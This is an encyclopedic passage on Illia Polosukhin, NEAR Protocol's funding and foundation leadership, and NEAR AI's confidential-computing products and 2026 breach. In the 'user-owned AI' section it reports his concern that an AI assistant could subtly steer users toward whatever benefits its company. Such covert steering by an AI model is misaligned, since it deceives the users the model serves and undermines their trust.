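By August 2019, developers could join a beta program. The main network went live quietly on April 22, 2020, and the team announced it on May 4 together with a $21.6 million token sale. Andreessen Horowitz led the sale and some 40 other firms joined, according to CoinDesk's *NEAR Protocol Launches Following $21M Token Sale Led by Andreessen Horowitz*. In the earlier round, investors had bought the right to receive tokens after the launch. Skidanov said the company had avoided a public sale mainly because US regulators might treat it as an unregistered offering of securities. He said the team's share of the tokens was under 5% and the investors' share was a little over 15%.

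At first, the NEAR Foundation ran all the validators, The Block reported in *Andreessen Horowitz leads $21.6M token sale for NEAR's proof-of-stake blockchain*. Users had to trust one organization, so the two-thirds rule gave them little protection at this stage. Outside validators took over in September, and a vote in October enabled token transfers. Polosukhin dates the launch to October, while most press reports date it to April. Sharding, the central feature of the design, only began in 2021.

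NEAR.ai's founders could not have used their own network to pay a student 15 cents until transfers began in October 2020, more than two years after they had planned to spend six months on the network. In the summer of 2020, ForkLog asked Skidanov what people would use it for. He expected games and financial applications in the next year or two, and later mentioned music, visual art and digital identity. Paying people for training data was not among his examples, and the return to AI didn't come until 2024.

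Sources give two founding years because the AI company, NEAR.ai, started in 2017 and the blockchain project began in 2018. SiliconANGLE's *Dapps startup Near raises $21M in token raise led by Andreessen Horowitz* (2020) uses 2018, while NEAR's timeline has the founders starting "NEAR" in 2017.

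## Leading the NEAR Foundation and starting NEAR AI

Independent validators, not the NEAR Foundation, run the blockchain. The foundation's influence comes from its treasury, which it spends on developers, shared services and promotion. As a Swiss Stiftung, a type of foundation under close state supervision, it can use the money only for its stated purpose. Polosukhin has served on both its council, which has the final say on major decisions, and its executive team, which handles daily business.

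### Money and leadership

Investors provided most of the money in early 2022. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that later went bankrupt, led a $150 million round in January, according to ForkLog, and the investment firm Tiger Global led a $350 million round in April. Together with the $12.1 million raised in 2019 and the $21.6 million raised in 2020, these rounds total about $534 million. Published totals range from about $500 million, which matches the two 2022 rounds alone, to about $650 million, which may include public token sales or money that other NEAR projects raised.

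An even larger figure, $800 million, refers to programs announced in October 2021 to fund growth on the network (NEAR Foundation, 2021). It includes $350 million from a group called Proximity Labs, which is easy to confuse with the Tiger Global round, also $350 million.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Polosukhin helped start the Unchain Fund, which collected cryptocurrency for humanitarian aid. Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute credits him with initiating it, but does so in a profile of him as a successful graduate, which is likely to favor him.

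Marieke Flament became chief executive of the NEAR Foundation in January 2022, and Chris Donovan held the post by the time Polosukhin returned to the council in 2023. That November, Polosukhin took over as chief executive and Donovan became chief operating officer, as the foundation announced in *Enter the Black Dragon*. Both men kept their council seats, so they helped oversee the executive team they led.

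Two months later Polosukhin cut about 40% of the staff, or 35 people, mainly in marketing, business development and community work, according to The Block's *Near Foundation to cut staff by 40%, says treasury 'remains strong'* (2024). He said a review had found that the foundation was too slow and was trying to do too much at once, and he expected it to keep shrinking as other groups took over its work.

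The foundation held $285 million in cash, $70 million in investments and loans, and 305 million NEAR tokens worth $1.1 billion, so about three-quarters of its wealth was in its own network's token. At the August 2026 price of $1.76, the same number of tokens would be worth about $537 million.

Polosukhin has cited user numbers as a sign of progress. In December 2023 he reported 7 million monthly active accounts and 35 million accounts in total. In 2025 he told ForkLog that NEAR had around 50 million monthly active users, against a goal of a billion, but did not explain how he had counted them. These figures are better evidence of activity than of how many people use NEAR, because one person can open several accounts and a blockchain does not record who is behind them. The Block found that most of the 2023 surge in new addresses came in December, and linked it largely to a craze for inscriptions,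 pieces of data that people store on a blockchain and trade.

NEAR AI's team page lists Polosukhin as the company's founder as of December 2026. He was also on the NEAR Foundation's council in July 2026. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a company that serves the rival blockchain Solana, has since joined the council, according to the press release *Helius CEO Mert Mumtaz Joins the NEAR Foundation Council* (2026).

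It is less clear whether he is still the foundation's chief executive. His university's undated profile gives him that title, but NEAR Foundation (2025) called him only co-founder of NEAR Protocol when it announced five new executives that October. The Block did the same in August 2026, in *NEAR co-founder proposes protocol sovereign fund for long-term sustainability*. Neither source mentioned a resignation.

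### The AI Developer and the 1.4-trillion-parameter plan

Skidanov seems to have returned to AI first, reportedly starting a company called Yasna in December 2022. The two founders were working together again by May 22, 2024, when Polosukhin (2024) announced in *User-Owned AI is NEAR* a research laboratory led by both of them.

Polosukhin uses "user-owned AI" to mean AI whose users control their data and can check how the model was made and run. He wrote that he did not want "a few mega-corporations" to control intelligence, which he called the most powerful human resource. He also fears that an assistant could subtly steer its users, for example towards whatever benefits the company behind it. Users would have trouble noticing this from the answers alone, so he wants them to be able to check the system itself.

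The laboratory's first product was to be an "AI Developer" that would build complete applications from a user's description. This was close to NEAR.ai's earlier aim of getting computers to write programs, but narrower, because the applications were to be for Web3, the industry's name for services built on blockchains. Polosukhin also promised ways to collect data from crowds of people and reward them for it. Paying such contributors had been a problem for the company in 2018.

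NEAR AI then opened an early version of a general assistant, which it presented as the first step towards giving everyone an AI of their own. A much bigger plan followed in late 2024. In *NEAR AI Launches Research Hub to Build the Next Frontier AI Model*, Polosukhin described a model with 1.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), about 3.4 times the size of Meta's largest Llama model at the time.

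Researchers would first compete to train the best model with 0.5 billion parameters, and new contests would start every month. The best entrants would move on to models with 2 billion parameters, then 8, 30, 70 and 350 billion, and finally 1.4 trillion. Polosukhin imagined 1,000 people at the start and around 20 at the end. As the group shrank, the work would become less competitive and more collaborative.

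Small models are a cheap place to test ideas because training costs rise steeply with size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and that a model with N parameters needs about 20N tokens. The total is then:

6 × N × 20N = 120N²

If a graphics chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the 0.5-billion-parameter model once would cost about $40, so a thousand people could enter the first contest for about $40,000 in total. Training the 350-billion-parameter model would cost about $20 million, and the final model about $330 million. This rough estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but it agrees with Polosukhin's own figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars". The final model would cost more than all the cash the foundation had reported in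 January 2024, so the last stage needed a new source of money.

He proposed charging for use of the model. Anyone could inspect its code and training data and copy the finished model, but it would run only inside sealed hardware that required a payment for each use. The payments would repay those who funded the training and help fund the next model. This is more restrictive than an ordinary open-weight release, which people can download and run without paying the developer.

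The sealed hardware was the only part of the plan that survived. There is no sign that anyone trained the 1.4-trillion-parameter model. In mid-2026 NEAR AI was offering "leading open-weight models", and its list of research projects did not include a large model of its own. Its products did not include the AI Developer either. Skidanov, who was to lead the laboratory with Polosukhin, appears on neither the April 2026 team page nor the December one.

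### How confidential computing works

An ordinary AI service encrypts a user's question on its way to the provider. The provider has to decrypt the question before the model can process it, and from then on the user relies on the company's promises to keep it private. Confidential computing is designed to hide the question even from the company that operates the machine, by running the software in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

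The provider first loads its software into the sealed area. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It then uses a secret key tied to the chip to sign a certificate containing the fingerprint. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the public source code. If they match, the device sends its question in encrypted form, and only the software inside the sealed area can decrypt it. The answer comes back encrypted as well.

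Large models also need graphics chips, so those chips and the main processor both have to protect the data. NEAR AI uses Intel's TDX technology for the main processor and NVIDIA's confidential mode for the graphics chips. Much of the extra work is encrypting data as it moves between them. Estimates in 2025 put the slowdown at roughly 5%, which is small enough for a commercial service. A server that had handled 100 requests a second would handle about 95.

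The user still has to trust the chip makers. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the method builds on hardware from companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose chips produce the certificates. A design flaw or a stolen signing key could make an unsafe machine look safe. Polosukhin's system moves some of the trust from AI companies to a few hardware companies, which is an awkward result for someone worried about concentrated power. However, the chip makers have less reason to read users' questions, and outside auditors can check the published code.

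The software is another weak point. A matching fingerprint proves only that the expected program is running, so the certificate will be valid even if that program has a security hole.

In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models, to execute code on one of its servers. According to NEAR AI (2026), the attacker could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as the server processed them on November 8. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system outside the sealed hardware. NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had accessed stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

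In a statement quoted by Park (2026) in *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach*, the company acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator, but not from a flaw in the software inside the protected environment. Polosukhin had made a stronger promise when he launched the research hub, writing that people could use such a network while "100% certain" that others would not see their data.

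### Products and usage

NEAR AI published a paper on confidential machine learning in March 2025 and launched its main products, NEAR AI Cloud and Private Chat, on December 3, according to its blog. Cloud lets other companies send questions to models running in sealed hardware. Private Chat was for individuals, and the company had retired it by the time of the breach, less than a year after the launch.

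In February 2026 NEAR AI added "anonymous access" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is presumably a weaker kind of privacy, because the company that runs the model still has to read the question. NEAR AI can hide who is asking, but a name or address in the text could identify the user.

Later that month, *NEAR AI Launches IronClaw, Confidential GPU Marketplace, and Multimodal Confidential Inference* (2026) announced IronClaw, software for running AI agents, and a marketplace for confidential graphics chips. An agent that reads someone's email needs a password or access key. In *Why AI Agents Are Still Useless* (2026), an episode of the Bankless podcast, Polosukhin complained that the popular agent program OpenClaw sends such secrets to the companies that run the models, where they end up in logs. IronClaw keeps these secrets away from the model. When the model requests an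 email, a separate part of the software uses the key to fetch it.

The customers include Venice, a privacy-focused AI service, and Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser. NEAR AI names such partners on its public pages but gives no revenue or total number of users there, so its size is hard to judge. An outside figure suggests the whole market was still small. Miller says TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass each day through OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to many AI providers. That is at most 125 billion tokens a day for all of them together, not counting customers who connect directly.

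NEAR Intents, a trading service on the blockchain side, has much larger numbers. A user states the result they want, such as exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, and the system finds a way to deliver it. Its total trading volume grew from $2 billion in October 2025 to $33.2 billion a year later, according to Chae Dong-su (2026) of the Korean news site Wikitree. Lyon's *NEAR Intents hacked days after freezing stolen Bitget funds* reports that the service lost $3.8 million to a hack on October 1, 2026. The foundation says that Intents powers AI agents, but the volume counts the value of everything traded, so it doesn't measure revenue or how much people use NEAR AI.

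### A return to the first plan, or a new use for a token?

Polosukhin presents NEAR AI as a return to the original idea, which he described to ForkLog as talking to a computer that writes all the code itself and creates applications as needed. On this view, the blockchain was a long detour that produced the payment system the first company had lacked.

NEAR may instead have taken up AI because it was the next popular technology and the project had a token to support. ForkLog's interviewer hinted at this. He listed USN, a dollar-linked coin that NEAR launched when similar coins were fashionable, then its partnerships with apps that paid users for tapping or walking, and then AI, and asked whether the focus was constantly shifting. Zen, writing for the crypto news outlet PANews, was milder, linking the executive hires of October 2025 partly to growing competition and the "scarce attention"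 of developers and investors, and partly to the new AI strategy.

Polosukhin replied to ForkLog that NEAR's goal was "not to chase hypes". He said anyone could build anything on a blockchain, and that the partnerships were ways to bring its technology to more people. He made a similar point about private AI, saying the word "AI" mattered less than using AI to bring NEAR's capabilities to people. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but also makes AI sound like another way to find users for the blockchain.

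The May 2024 announcement is the best evidence for his account. In it, the two founders reunited, put a program-writing tool first and returned to the problem of paying people for data. Founders who only wanted to look fashionable could have chosen a project less like their earlier work. They had also worked on AI before they had a token, so they did not invent their interest in it for the market.

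Later events fit his account less well. The program-writing tool disappeared, Skidanov is no longer listed, and the company now mainly sells private access to models that other people trained. That business serves the idea of user-owned AI, which Polosukhin set out in 2024, but it was not the 2017 plan. It also does not obviously need a blockchain. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026 and that Anthropic had published a paper on it, and the hardware they would use works without a token. NEAR AI itself announced crypto payments only in January 2026, a month after Cloud opened, which suggests that the service could work without them.

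There is still a financial motive. Most of the foundation's reported wealth was in NEAR tokens, and Polosukhin told ForkLog that his own portfolio was "mainly NEAR". The 2024 post presented AI as the next stage of the blockchain's roadmap, with the foundation paying for it. The two organizations have also shared senior staff. George Zeng was both the foundation's chief product officer and NEAR AI's general manager at the same time.

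None of this proves that the token was the reason for the change. Polosukhin also supports the token openly in other ways. In August 2026, according to The Block, he proposed a fund that would use the network's revenue to buy NEAR and spend part of the yield on security and other shared costs. NEAR's price had fallen 29% over the previous year, even though NEAR AI launched its main products during that time.
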